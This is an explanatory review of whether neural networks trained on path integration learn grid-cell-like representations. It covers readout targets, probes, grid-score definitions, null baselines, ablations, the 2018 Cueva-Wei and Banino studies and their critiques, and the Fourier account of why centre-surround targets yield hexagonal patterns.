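# How the choice of readout or probe affects claims that neural networks learn brain-like representations

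## Grid cells, readouts and probes: what is being measured

Computational neuroscientists train artificial neural networks on tasks that animals also perform, then compare the networks' units with neurons recorded from a brain. When the two match closely, researchers often argue that if training on a task was enough to produce a code in the network, perhaps solving the same task is why the brain uses that code. A long dispute over this kind of argument concerns grid cells, neurons that each fire at multiple locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern as an animal moves around.

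Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained many networks to track their position from a starting point and a stream of velocities. Some networks learned to output x and y coordinates. Others learned to output the activity of a population of simulated neurons, each with one preferred location and a ring of suppression around it. Most networks of both kinds solved the task, defined as a position error below 10 cm. Units with hexagonal firing patterns appeared only in networks trained with the simulated neurons, and only for particular shapes of those neurons' response. Since both kinds of network had the same task, the task alone cannot account for the hexagonal patterns.

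### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky found neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a preferred part of its surroundings. O'Keefe named them place cells. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, notes that this firing persists whichever way the rat is facing, and even when landmarks are missing or the lighting changes. In a small laboratory box, a place cell usually has one or two firing spots. Grid cells, which Hafting and colleagues reported later, in 2005, are upstream in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each has many round, evenly spaced firing spots that cover the floor in a hexagonal lattice.

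Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, and their lattices differ only by a shift. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 from each module to the next. If one module's firing pattern repeats every 40 cm, the next module's might repeat every 48 to 60 cm.

A grid module's lattice repeats along two directions, so an animal that walks one full period along either of them brings the module back to the same state. The possible states of the module's joint activity therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which cannot be seen in a single cell's firing pattern. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found this torus in all six modules they examined while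 the animals foraged. In five of the six, it persisted during REM sleep, when the rats were not moving around.

Grid cells are usually thought to perform path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* explains that grid cells keep updating in the dark. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, describe why a module suits this task. If a grid cell is active and the animal takes one step north, the next cell to fire must be the one whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever of the first cell's firing spots the animal was in. Neurons with several irregularly scattered spots would need a separate rule for every combination of active cells.

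Researchers disagree about how firmly experiments support this role. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. They put most weight on a study in which deleting one type of glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, cite the same study but write that there is little direct evidence, because experimenters struggle to isolate grid cells from the rest of the entorhinal cortex. Jeffery suspects that path integration depends on more than the grid cells.

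Grid cells make an attractive test for trained networks. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any network able to find ripe apples in photographs will form some representation of round red objects, so finding the same representation in a brain is not very surprising. A hexagonal lattice is much more surprising, because the velocity inputs contain no hexagonal structure and the task of reporting position doesn't call for any. If a network produced hexagons from path integration alone, that would be real evidence that path integration explains them, provided that no other part of the design had introduced them.

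### The standard experiment

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, published an early version of the experiment, and later groups have kept its outline. Sorscher and colleagues use a plain form of it. A simulated animal wanders around a square arena 2.2 m on a side. At each time step its velocity $v_t$, two numbers, enters a recurrent network, meaning one whose units feed back into each other:

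$$r_{t+1} = \sigma(J r_t + M v_t), \qquad \hat p_t = W r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the activity of 4,096 hidden units, $J$ contains the connections among them, $M$ contains the weights on the velocity input, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit. The matrix $W$ is the readout, the output layer that turns hidden activity into an answer $\hat p_t$. Gradient descent adjusts $J$, $M$ and $W$ together until $\hat p_t$ is close to the readout target, the signal the researcher chose for the network to produce.

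A network can be trained to path integrate using different output targets that specify the animal's position. Cueva and Wei used x and y coordinates. Sorscher and colleagues used the activity of 512 simulated place cells. Each cell's response has a central bump and an inhibitory surround, and resembles a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell curve minus a wide one.

After training, the researcher sends the simulated animal on long walks, divides the floor into small squares and averages each hidden unit's activity in every square to produce the unit's rate map. Physiologists make the same kind of map from a neuron's spikes, so the two can be compared directly. But averaging over all headings hides the directional preference of some entorhinal cells, which fire on a hexagonal lattice only when the animal is heading in a certain direction.

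### Scoring a hexagon

Nobody wants to judge 4,096 maps by eye, so researchers compute a grid score for each:

1. Slide a copy of the rate map over the original and compute the correlation between them at every shift. The resulting picture is the autocorrelogram. For a hexagonal lattice it has a central peak with six others around it.
2. Cut out a ring that contains the six outer peaks and excludes the central one, which would match itself at any rotation.
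3. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and correlate each rotated version with the original.
4. Take the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees and subtract the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150.

In symbols, as *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (2026) applies it to artificial units,

$$G = \min(r_{60}, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30}, r_{90}, r_{150}).$$

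Rotating a hexagonal lattice by 60 or 120 degrees aligns its peaks with the original peaks, while rotating it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees moves peaks onto gaps. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the grid score lies between −2 and 2. A square lattice looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so $r_{90}$ equals 1 and the score cannot exceed zero.

Other versions of the formula can give different scores for the same map. *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA* (2015) averages the correlations within each group before subtracting. For an imperfect lattice with correlations of 0.5 at 60 and 120 degrees, 0.1 at 30 and 150, and −0.4 at 90, the minimum-and-maximum rule gives 0.40. The averaging rule gives about 0.57, because the deep trough at 90 degrees raises the score. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the averaging rule would classify the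 unit as a grid cell. The 2015 paper also computes a "squareness" score, because its model tended to produce rectangular patterns when unconstrained. A study that computed only the hexagonal score would record those units as failures and might miss that they had a lattice.

A unit can have a high grid score without being a grid cell, whichever formula is used. One reason, given by Wilming, König and colleagues (2018) in *Entorhinal cortex receptive fields are modulated by spatial attention, even without movement*, is that the autocorrelogram discards the size of the changes in firing rate. A neuron that fires almost evenly everywhere, with a little noise, can have the same score as one that goes from silence to a burst. Schaeffer and colleagues found high scores in units whose maps had triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern, so they treat the number of units above a threshold as an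 upper bound on the number of grid cells.

A noisy map is more likely to look hexagonal by chance if it is scored several ways and only the best score is kept. *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* scores each neuron on up to 30 rings of different widths and keeps the best result. Testing many units also makes false positives more likely. If one noise map in a thousand passes the threshold, and the maps are independent, a network of 4,096 units will contain about four false grid cells on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

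The score is also calculated one cell at a time, so it provides little information about modules. *CANNs* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for analysing such data, compares the grid scores of 2,207 neurons from 20 entorhinal modules with a measure of how tightly each neuron's firing clusters on its module's torus. Higher grid scores went with tighter clustering in every module, but the average correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.51, so a neuron with a regular grid pattern can still fire diffusely on the torus, and vice versa.

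### Readout target, probe and labelling rule

The cutoff and the formula are choices about counting. They belong to a different stage of the work from the choice of what the network should output, and a small example makes the difference exact. Let an input $x$ feed hidden units $h = Ux$, which feed an output $\hat y = Wh$. Training reduces the squared error $L = \tfrac12\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2$ against a target $y$. The chain rule gives

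$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(\hat y - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = W^{\top}(\hat y - y)\,x^{\top}.$$

The target appears in the update for $U$, the layer below the readout, because each output's error travels back through the readout weights and changes what the hidden units respond to. Suppose $x = 1$, two hidden units are both at 0.5, and the readout weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 0. With the same input and starting weights, gradient descent strengthens the first hidden unit and weakens the second if the target is 1, and does the opposite if the target is −1.

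Recurrent networks work the same way, except that errors also travel back through earlier time steps. The number of outputs in the target matters too. If the target is x and y, the error signal from the current output can push the hidden units in only two independent directions, compared with as many as 512 if the target is 512 simulated place cells. Two targets that specify the same position can therefore train different hidden layers, although this does not yet explain hexagonal firing patterns.

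A probe is a decoder that a researcher fits after training has ended. The researcher freezes $U$, picks a quantity $z$, such as position, heading or the colour of the nearest wall, and adjusts a new matrix $D$ until $Dh$ predicts $z$. Fitting a probe does not change $h$, but the choice of probe can change the researcher's conclusion. A flexible probe may recover something that a linear one misses, and either may recover something the network never uses. Neural regression is a probe in which $z$ is recorded brain activity.

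Decoders are also used to measure position error, where they attract less attention. A network trained on simulated place cells does not output a position, so researchers have to convert its output into one before measuring the error in centimetres. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a separate small network to do the conversion. A claim that two networks with different targets track position equally well therefore depends partly on this kind of conversion.

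A labelling rule changes how many units count as a given cell type, without changing the network or the decoder. In the same paper, Li and colleagues arranged images of digits and everyday objects on a plane, trained a network to predict each image's location there, and found units with scattered firing spots. They say the spots did not form typical hexagonal grids, but still suggest that grid cells are a universal representation for spatial and non-spatial tasks. A rule requiring sixfold symmetry would have removed the non-spatial half of the evidence. Physiologists have the same problem with real neurons. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2023) report in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* that different methods identify different place cells.

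### Null baselines and ablations

A null baseline is one protection against a lenient rule. It is the result of the same measurement on something that lacks the claimed property. For grid scores, Sorscher and colleagues generate random maps containing only low spatial frequencies, in effect smoothed noise, and score them the same way as the real maps. Physiologists more often shift a neuron's activity in time relative to the animal's path. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* does this 1,000 times per cell and accepts only cells whose score exceeds the resulting chance level. For a probe, the natural baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture. If position can be decoded from the untrained network, decoding it from the trained one is weak evidence that training produced the representation.

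The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of score. Wilming and colleagues recorded 141 entorhinal neurons in monkeys that kept their eyes still while attending to a moving dot. They classified 20 neurons (14%) as grid cells, using the grid score and a measure of how strongly firing varied over space, with a threshold set so that fewer than 5% of simulated non-grid cells would pass. When they applied the same threshold to 307 neurons from the hippocampus, where nobody had reported grid cells, 8.5% passed. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 7 of the 141 entorhinal neurons would be expected to pass by chance, and at 8.5%, about 12. Twenty is more than either, but the evidence weakens from p < 0.0001 to p = 0.016. For artificial networks, smoothed noise is probably a harder test than shuffling, because their maps tend to be smooth whether or not they are hexagonal.

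A unit that beats every baseline may still contribute nothing to the network's performance. To test this, researchers remove units, usually by setting their activity to zero, and measure performance again. They can do this in two ways, which test different things.

Suppose two hidden units, A and B, both carry the same signal $s$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A readout trained to reproduce $s$ has a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. If a researcher removes A and keeps this readout (a fixed-readout ablation), the output is always 0 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which shows that the network relied on A. If the researcher instead trains a new readout on what remains (a refitted-readout ablation), it puts a weight of 1 on B and the error returns to 0, which shows that B also carried the information. Someone who ran only the fixed version might wrongly conclude that A alone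 carried the signal, and someone who ran only the refitted version might wrongly conclude that A did not matter.

Removing B instead leaves the fixed readout's error at 0, although B carries the same information as A. If training had given each unit a weight of one half, removing either would have produced an error of 0.25. The result of a fixed-readout ablation therefore depends partly on how training distributed weight among interchangeable units, which may depend on the random starting weights. Ablations also need a null baseline, usually the removal of the same number of randomly chosen units. In a recurrent network, it also matters whether the units are removed only from the readout's input or from the recurrent loop too, because removing them from the loop can corrupt the running estimate of position before it reaches any decoder. Lesions in animals fit neither category neatly, because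 the rest of the brain keeps learning after the damage.

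## The first reports of grid-like units in 2018

Two papers from 2018 started the line of work behind the grid-cell dispute. Cueva and Wei, at Columbia University, trained a small network to output x and y coordinates. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They trained a larger network to output simulated place-cell and head-direction activity, then built it into an agent that navigated virtual mazes. Both groups reported units that resembled grid cells, and both found that the resemblance depended on constraints they had added to training. Cueva and Wei mention an earlier study, from 2016, in which Kanitscheider and Fiete trained recurrent networks on several navigation tasks and reported no grid-like patterns.

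### A network that outputs coordinates

Cueva and Wei's network had 100 recurrent units and two inputs, the simulated animal's speed and its heading. The internal state $x_i$ of each unit followed

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W^{\text{rec}}_{ij} u_j + \sum_k W^{\text{in}}_{ik} I_k + b_i + \xi_i, \qquad u_i = \tanh(x_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the unit's activity, $I_k$ are the inputs, $b_i$ is a learned constant and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so activity could be negative, which a firing rate cannot be. The readout was two weighted sums of the 100 activities, one for x and one for y.

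Training reduced the squared position error plus two penalties, one on large input and output weights and one on squared activity, which Cueva and Wei call a metabolic cost. They also set the speed input to zero much of the time, for example in 90% of time steps, so that the network had to remember its position despite the noise. Grid-like units appeared only when training included both the noise and the metabolic cost.

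Cueva and Wei sorted the units by examining their rate maps. Some had several round firing spots on a regular lattice. Many fired along part of the boundary, typically one wall, like border cells in the entorhinal cortex. Others fired in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. Border units appeared earlier in training than grid-like units. This roughly matches the order in young rats, whose border cells are present about two weeks after birth and whose grid cells mature at about four weeks.

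Networks trained in a square arena tended to develop rectangular lattices, while those trained in hexagonal and triangular arenas came closer to the triangular lattice (usually called hexagonal) of real grid cells. Real grid cells keep this lattice even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggest that laboratory rats may have experienced enclosures of other shapes, and propose testing whether rats raised in a single square environment develop square lattices. Selecting units by the usual grid score would exclude the clearest ones from the square arena, because square lattices score low.

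The network's only inputs were speed and heading, but these still carried information about the shape of the room. Whenever a step would have taken the simulated animal outside, the program redrew its heading until the step stayed inside, so headings near a wall had different statistics from headings elsewhere. The network used this difference, since its squared error grew roughly linearly while the animal stayed clear of the walls and fell after an encounter with one. A triangular lattice in a hexagonal arena is therefore weak evidence that path integration favours hexagons, because the walls already meet at 120 degrees.

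Dorrell and Whittington point out that a path-integration model from before the discovery of grid cells predicted square lattices. Its designers wanted a finite set of neurons to cover unlimited space, and a code that repeats in either squares or hexagons does that. Path integration could therefore favour a periodic code without favouring a hexagonal one.

Cueva and Wei acknowledge other mismatches. Their lattices had few periods and lacked the multiple sizes found across the brain's series of modules. The trained connections also did not resemble those that standard hand-built models of grid cells require.

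### An LSTM trained on simulated place cells

Banino and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets. The LSTM had 128 units and received forward speed and turning velocity as inputs. It fed a linear layer of 512 units, each a weighted sum of the LSTM's outputs plus a constant. The linear layer fed two groups of outputs, which had to match the activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. Each place cell's target was a Gaussian bump around a random location, with no inhibitory ring, and the targets were normalised so that the activity of all 256 cells added up to one.

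During training, a procedure called dropout silenced a random half of the linear layer at every time step. Banino and colleagues compare this to noise in the brain.

The trained network's mean position error after a 15-second walk was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained one. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) counted as grid-like. Another 10.2% resembled head-direction cells and 8.7% resembled border cells. The spacing of the grid-like units fell into three clusters, at about 47, 70 and 106 cm. The ratio between neighbouring clusters was about 1.5, which is within the range for rodents. When Banino and colleagues trained the network 100 times from different random starts, an average of 23% of units counted as grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

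Banino, Barry and colleagues' *Supplemental Information for Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018) gives the details of the score. They scored each map on rings of increasing size and kept the highest result. To set a threshold, they cut each rate map into its separate firing spots, scattered the spots at random 100 times, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, though the reporting form attached to the paper gives the 99th. The average threshold was 0.37. Scoring the units of 500 untrained networks gave a lower threshold, so they kept the first, stricter one.

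At a 5% false-positive rate, about 26 of the 512 units would pass by chance, so 129 is far more than would be expected from scattered spots. The excess was stable across 100 repeats of the training, but because every run used the same threshold, the repeats cannot establish whether scattered spots are the right comparison.

### The navigation results

Banino and colleagues built the path integrator to test whether a grid-like code helps an agent go directly to a remembered goal. They placed the network inside a larger agent and trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A vision module supplied estimates of place and heading 5% of the time. A second LSTM chose the actions. It received the linear layer's current activity and a stored copy of the layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. In principle, comparing the two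 patterns gives the direction and distance to the goal. In this version, 21.4% of the linear units met the criterion for grid-like units.

Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points. The table shows average scores for this agent, an agent that instead received the true activity of simulated place and head-direction cells, a standard agent with no spatial code, and a professional human player who had 10 practice episodes.

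| Maze | Grid-like code | Place-cell code | No spatial code | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger version with doors, no retraining | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | – |

Unlike the place-cell agent, the first agent also took shortcuts as soon as doors opened, including one through a corridor it had never entered. When the researchers replaced its stored goal pattern with one from a random location, it went straight to that location and circled it.

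These results are good evidence that the linear layer's activity is a useful input for planning a route, but weaker evidence that its hexagonal firing patterns make it useful, because none of the comparison agents received a linear layer trained without dropout. Such a layer would have provided a learned spatial code without grid-like units.

The closest test is a lesion experiment in which Banino and colleagues silenced the quarter of the goal pattern with the highest grid scores. The agent then averaged 126.1 points, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter and 151.7 when they silenced units with several firing spots but low grid scores. Silencing the grid-like units hurt performance more, but the difference was modest (an effect size of 0.38). The comparison was also slightly uneven, because they protected strongly directional units from the random lesion but don't describe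 doing so for the grid-like lesion. In the original path integrator, 11% of the grid-like units were directional.

### Filtered noise and a missing wall

Sorscher and colleagues later compared the published rate maps with their smoothed-noise maps, a stricter null baseline. In the version they describe, these maps were 40 pixels wide and contained no spatial wavelengths shorter than 16 pixels, so they had smooth bumps but no lattice.

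The units of Banino and colleagues did not have higher grid scores than these noise maps, and Sorscher and colleagues call the two distributions of scores indistinguishable. If they are, roughly a quarter of the noise maps would also have passed the threshold that 25.2% of the units passed. Sorscher and colleagues also compared the 25 most grid-like units with the 25 most grid-like cells from each of two sets of recordings, and the artificial units were visibly less regular.

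The two baselines probably give different results because their bumps are spaced differently. Scattered firing spots can fall close together and leave wide gaps elsewhere, whereas the bumps in filtered noise have a typical distance from one another. A map can therefore exceed the first baseline just by having evenly spaced bumps. The maps lost their periodic structure without dropout, but dropout may have produced bumps of a characteristic size with no consistent sixfold arrangement. The three clusters of spacing do not establish whether the maps are lattices, because a bumpy map has a measurable spacing either way.

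Sorscher and colleagues also removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the training arena. The activity of the hidden units usually froze at the values it had reached at the boundary, whereas biological grid cells go on firing in a spatially informative way. Adding up velocities works the same on both sides of a wall, so a network that freezes has learned something narrower that is tied to the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues trained a simpler network on place-cell targets, with a small penalty on its recurrent weights, and it kept tracking position well beyond the walls, so the freezing is not explained simply by the readout target having no place cells outside the arena. Banino and colleagues' agent succeeded in a larger maze, but it could see its surroundings, so its success does not contradict the freezing.

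### Dropout, learning rate and optimiser

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like units emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate", and in the same paragraph that regularisation such as dropout was critical. How dropout can change the hidden code without changing the task is easiest to see with a squared error. Let linear unit $i$ have activity $g_i$ and output weights $c_i$. Dropout silences each unit with probability $p$ and scales up the survivors to keep the average output the same. The expected error is then

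$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i g_i - y \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i g_i^2\,\lVert c_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalizes activity, much like Cueva and Wei's metabolic cost. One unit with activity 1 and weight 1 adds 1 to the sum in that penalty. Four units, each with activity 1 and weight ¼, produce the same output but add only ¼ in total, so dropout favours codes spread over many units. The penalty has its full weight at $p = 0.5$ and almost disappears at $p = 0.001$. The formula is only approximate for the cross-entropy loss that Banino and colleagues used. It also does not explain why a spread-out code should be periodic, which depends on the spatial frequencies in the target.

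A later argument led to a more thorough test. In reply to critics, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, defended the claim that plain Gaussian targets can produce lattices, and released code in support. The code used an architecture like that of Banino and colleagues, with an LSTM, a dense layer after it and 50% dropout, and it produced square lattices. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, took it apart:

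- They varied the dropout rate from 0 to about 0.6. Reducing or removing dropout made the lattices disappear, and the position error did not get worse.
- They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 0.0001. The lattices disappeared.
- They replaced the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent. The lattices disappeared again.
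- They mapped the LSTM's own recurrent units and found no lattices there.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that none of the three training choices matters for path integration. Their account is consistent for dropout and the optimiser but not for the learning rate. According to the caption of the relevant plot, a high learning rate improves path integration, but according to the text it does not. These lattices were square, and the score measured fourfold symmetry. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rerun the original network and its 129 units, although the result of the original no-dropout control is consistent with theirs.

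The 2018 result could still be interesting even though it depends on dropout, because brains are noisy too. It would suggest that path integration with unreliable neurons produces a periodic code, which Cueva and Wei's experiments with noise also support. This claim is narrower than the one about generic networks, however, and it doesn't explain why the choice between Adam and gradient descent should matter.

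### Grid-like units beside the readout

The absence of lattices in the LSTM matters because of how the layers connect. Write $m$ for the activity of the 128 LSTM units and $g$ for the 512 linear units. Then

$$g = Am + b, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Cg + c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(CA\,m + Cb + c\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted place-cell activity and softmax is the function that makes it add up to one. There is no nonlinear step between $A$ and $C$. After training, when dropout is off, one could multiply the two matrices together, delete the linear layer and get exactly the same place-cell output. The network would path integrate as accurately as before without containing a single grid-like unit.

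Rate maps are averages, so the same algebra applies to them. Each linear unit's map is a weighted sum of the 128 LSTM maps plus a constant. If a linear unit's map is a lattice and none of the LSTM maps is, the weights in $A$ have combined other patterns into a lattice. The linear layer therefore resembles a probe, except that its errors also shaped the LSTM during training. A lattice in this layer shows that the recurrent activity contains enough spatial information to construct one, but so do many codes that look nothing like grid cells.

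The linear layer does not feed back into the LSTM, so silencing the layer's grid-like units could spoil the output but could not disturb the LSTM's running estimate of position. In the leading models of real grid cells, the cells themselves update this estimate. In the circuit Dorrell and Whittington describe, each grid cell excites partner cells that share its lattice but also prefer one direction of movement, and these project back to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Recent estimates of connections in the entorhinal cortex match this pattern. Sorscher and colleagues cite this difference between the LSTM network and the grid-cell models as a reason for using a simpler network, whose grid-like units are recurrently connected. Cueva and Wei's grid-like units were also recurrently connected, so this objection does not apply to their network.

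Banino and colleagues had an anatomical reason for their arrangement, since entorhinal grid cells project to the hippocampus, where the place cells are. But if the grid-like patterns arise only in the step just before the simulated place cells, they may result from the need to generate place-cell activity through one layer of weights, which is present whether or not the network path integrates.

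## Why a centre-surround readout produces hexagons

If generating place-cell activity through one layer of weights is enough to produce hexagonal patterns, the patterns should also appear in a model with no velocity input to integrate. Dordek, Soudry and colleagues described such a model in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), two years before Cueva and Wei published their network. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues extended its mathematics to networks that path integrate in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and developed the argument further in a 2023 paper. In this theory, the shape of the readout target sets the spacing of the pattern, and requiring activity to be non-negative makes the pattern hexagonal.

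### Hexagons without path integration

Dordek and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement, using place cells as the input and a grid cell as the output. The main pathway in the brain runs from grid cells to place cells, but they cite evidence that grid cells lose their pattern when experimenters silence place cells, and that place cells appear earlier in development. In their model, a simulated animal wanders a square arena while 625 place cells feed a single output unit. The connections change by Oja's rule, which strengthens a connection when its input and the output are active together and stops the weights from growing without limit.

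Earlier work had shown that this rule finds the first principal component of the inputs. Among all weighted sums of the inputs whose weights have the same total size, this is the one that varies most during the walk. Dordek and colleagues could therefore calculate the outcome directly as well as simulate it.

With unrestricted weights, both methods gave square patterns. Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues forbade negative weights, and the patterns became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 simulations, the mean grid score rose from 0.30 to 1.07. The hexagons also appeared when the weights started in square or striped patterns.

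Non-negative weights alone did not produce hexagons when the place cells were plain Gaussian bumps. Hexagons formed when each bump had an inhibitory ring that made its total activity zero. The ring was not required, however, because hexagons also formed with plain Gaussians when the output unit received the change in each place cell's activity from one time step to the next instead of its current activity. The property these successful inputs share is easiest to see in their spatial frequencies.

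### From reconstruction error to waves

Suppose the arena floor is divided into small squares. Let $P$ be a table with one row for each square and one column for each target cell, containing the activity that the readout should produce. Let $G$ be the corresponding table of hidden-unit activity, and $W$ the readout weights. The theory concerns which hidden maps $G$ minimize the error $\lVert P - GW\rVert^2$.

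Take one hidden unit with map $g$, and fix its total squared activity at $g^{\top}g = 1$, so that it cannot reduce the error just by being more active. The best readout weights for a given map are $g^{\top}P$. Substituting them gives

$$\lVert P - g g^{\top}P\rVert^2 = \lVert P\rVert^2 - g^{\top}\Sigma g, \qquad \Sigma = PP^{\top}.$$

The first term does not depend on $g$, so the best map maximizes $g^{\top}\Sigma g$. This map is again the first principal component, which is why a model with place cells as inputs and one with place cells as outputs lead to the same mathematics.

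The entry of $\Sigma$ for two locations is the sum, over all target cells, of the activity at one location times the activity at the other. It measures how similar the target pattern is in the two places. The best hidden maps depend on the targets only through $\Sigma$, so they would stay the same if a researcher replaced the 512 bumps with 512 scrambled mixtures of them that left $\Sigma$ unchanged. Sorscher and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that any stable set of spatial responses with the same correlations would do, so the targets need not look like place cells.

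Now suppose that all the target cells have the same shape and cover the floor densely and evenly, and ignore the walls. The similarity of two locations then depends only on the displacement between them, so $\Sigma(x,x') = C(x-x')$. Apply $\Sigma$ to a plane wave, a pattern of parallel ridges like corrugated iron:

$$\sum_{x'} C(x-x')\,e^{ik\cdot x'} = \hat C(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}.$$

Multiplying a plane wave by $\Sigma$ gives the same wave scaled by a number $\hat C(k)$, so plane waves are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\hat C(k)$ is the eigenvalue. The wavevector $k$ points across the ridges, and its length is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. Up to a constant, the eigenvalue equals $|\hat p(k)|^2$, the power of that wave in a single target cell's response. The best hidden map is therefore made of the waves that are strongest in that response.

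If the response is round, its power depends on a wave's length but not its direction. The best wavevectors then form a ring, and every mixture of waves from that ring reduces the error by the same amount, whether the mixture forms stripes, squares, hexagons or an irregular pattern.

Many hidden units together cover the strongest waves, but their individual maps are even less constrained. Multiplying $G$ by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if $W$ is multiplied by the inverse. Accurate output therefore shows which waves are present in the population, but not what any one unit's map looks like.

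### Three targets in a 2.2 m arena

A worked example shows how much depends on the exact shape of the target. The central bump has a width (standard deviation) of $s = 12$ cm and the surround has a width of 24 cm, the values Schaeffer and colleagues found best for producing grid cells. In two dimensions, the Fourier transform of a Gaussian of height 1 and width $s$ is $2\pi s^2 e^{-u}$, where $u = s^2k^2/2$. Doubling the width multiplies $2\pi s^2$ by four and changes $e^{-u}$ to $e^{-4u}$.

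| Target | Transform, up to a constant | Where the power is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{-u}$ | zero frequency |
| Normalised bumps (DoS) | $e^{-u} - e^{-4u}$ | wavelength of 78 cm |
| Equal-height bumps (DoG) | $e^{-u} - 4e^{-4u}$ | zero frequency, with a weak second peak at 55 cm |

A plain Gaussian has its highest power at zero frequency, which corresponds to a map with the same activity everywhere. Its power falls steadily as the wavelength gets shorter, so it does not favour any repeating pattern.

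For the difference of softmaxes, each bump is divided by its sum over all target cells. The wide bump covers four times the area, so it ends up a quarter as high, and the two have equal volumes that cancel at zero frequency. The transform peaks where its slope is zero:

$$e^{-u} = 4e^{-4u} \;\Rightarrow\; u = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 4 \approx 0.462 \;\Rightarrow\; k = \frac{\sqrt{2u}}{s} \approx 0.080 \text{ per cm}.$$

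The wavelength is $2\pi/k \approx 78$ cm, which is the distance between neighbouring rows of the hexagonal lattice. This distance is $\sqrt3/2$ times the spacing between neighbouring points, so the points are about 91 cm apart and the arena is only about 2.4 spacings wide.

The spacing is 7.55 times the width of the central bump. In simulations by Dordek and colleagues, it grew by about 7.5 cm for every centimetre of width, which agrees well with this ratio. The 2023 methods list widths of 20 and 40 cm, for which the same formula gives a spacing of about 151 cm.

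Equal heights change the result because the power is then greatest at zero frequency, where the transform is $1 - 4 = -3$ and the power is 9. At the non-zero peak, $u = \tfrac13\ln 16 \approx 0.924$, the transform is 0.298 and the power is 0.089, about a hundredth as much. This target has no power at the 78 cm wavelength, where the difference of softmaxes is strongest. The spectrum has this form because subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one of the same height leaves zero at the centre and negative values all around, with no central bump.

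The distinction has caused confusion because several papers described equal-height bumps but used normalised ones in their code, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues write the transform for one dimension, where doubling the width only doubles the front factor. Power at zero frequency is then about seven times the power at the non-zero peak, a smaller ratio that still leads to the same conclusion.

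Intermediate heights can also work. Normalisation makes the narrow bump $r = 4$ times as high as the wide one, and the non-zero peak is the strongest for $r$ between about 2.8 and 16. If the wavelength must fit inside the arena, the upper limit falls to about 13. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that the workable region spans less than a factor of ten.

The same reasoning explains why Dordek and colleagues could use plain Gaussians if they fed in changes in activity over time. Over a short step, a cell's activity changes in proportion to the slope of its bump, and taking the slope multiplies the power by $k^2$. The power becomes $k^2e^{-s^2k^2}$, which is zero at zero frequency and peaks at $k = 1/s$. For a 12 cm bump, the wavelength is about 75 cm, almost the same as with the inhibitory ring. All the successful inputs suppress slow variation across the arena, and the width of the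 bump suppresses fast variation, so only a band of frequencies remains.

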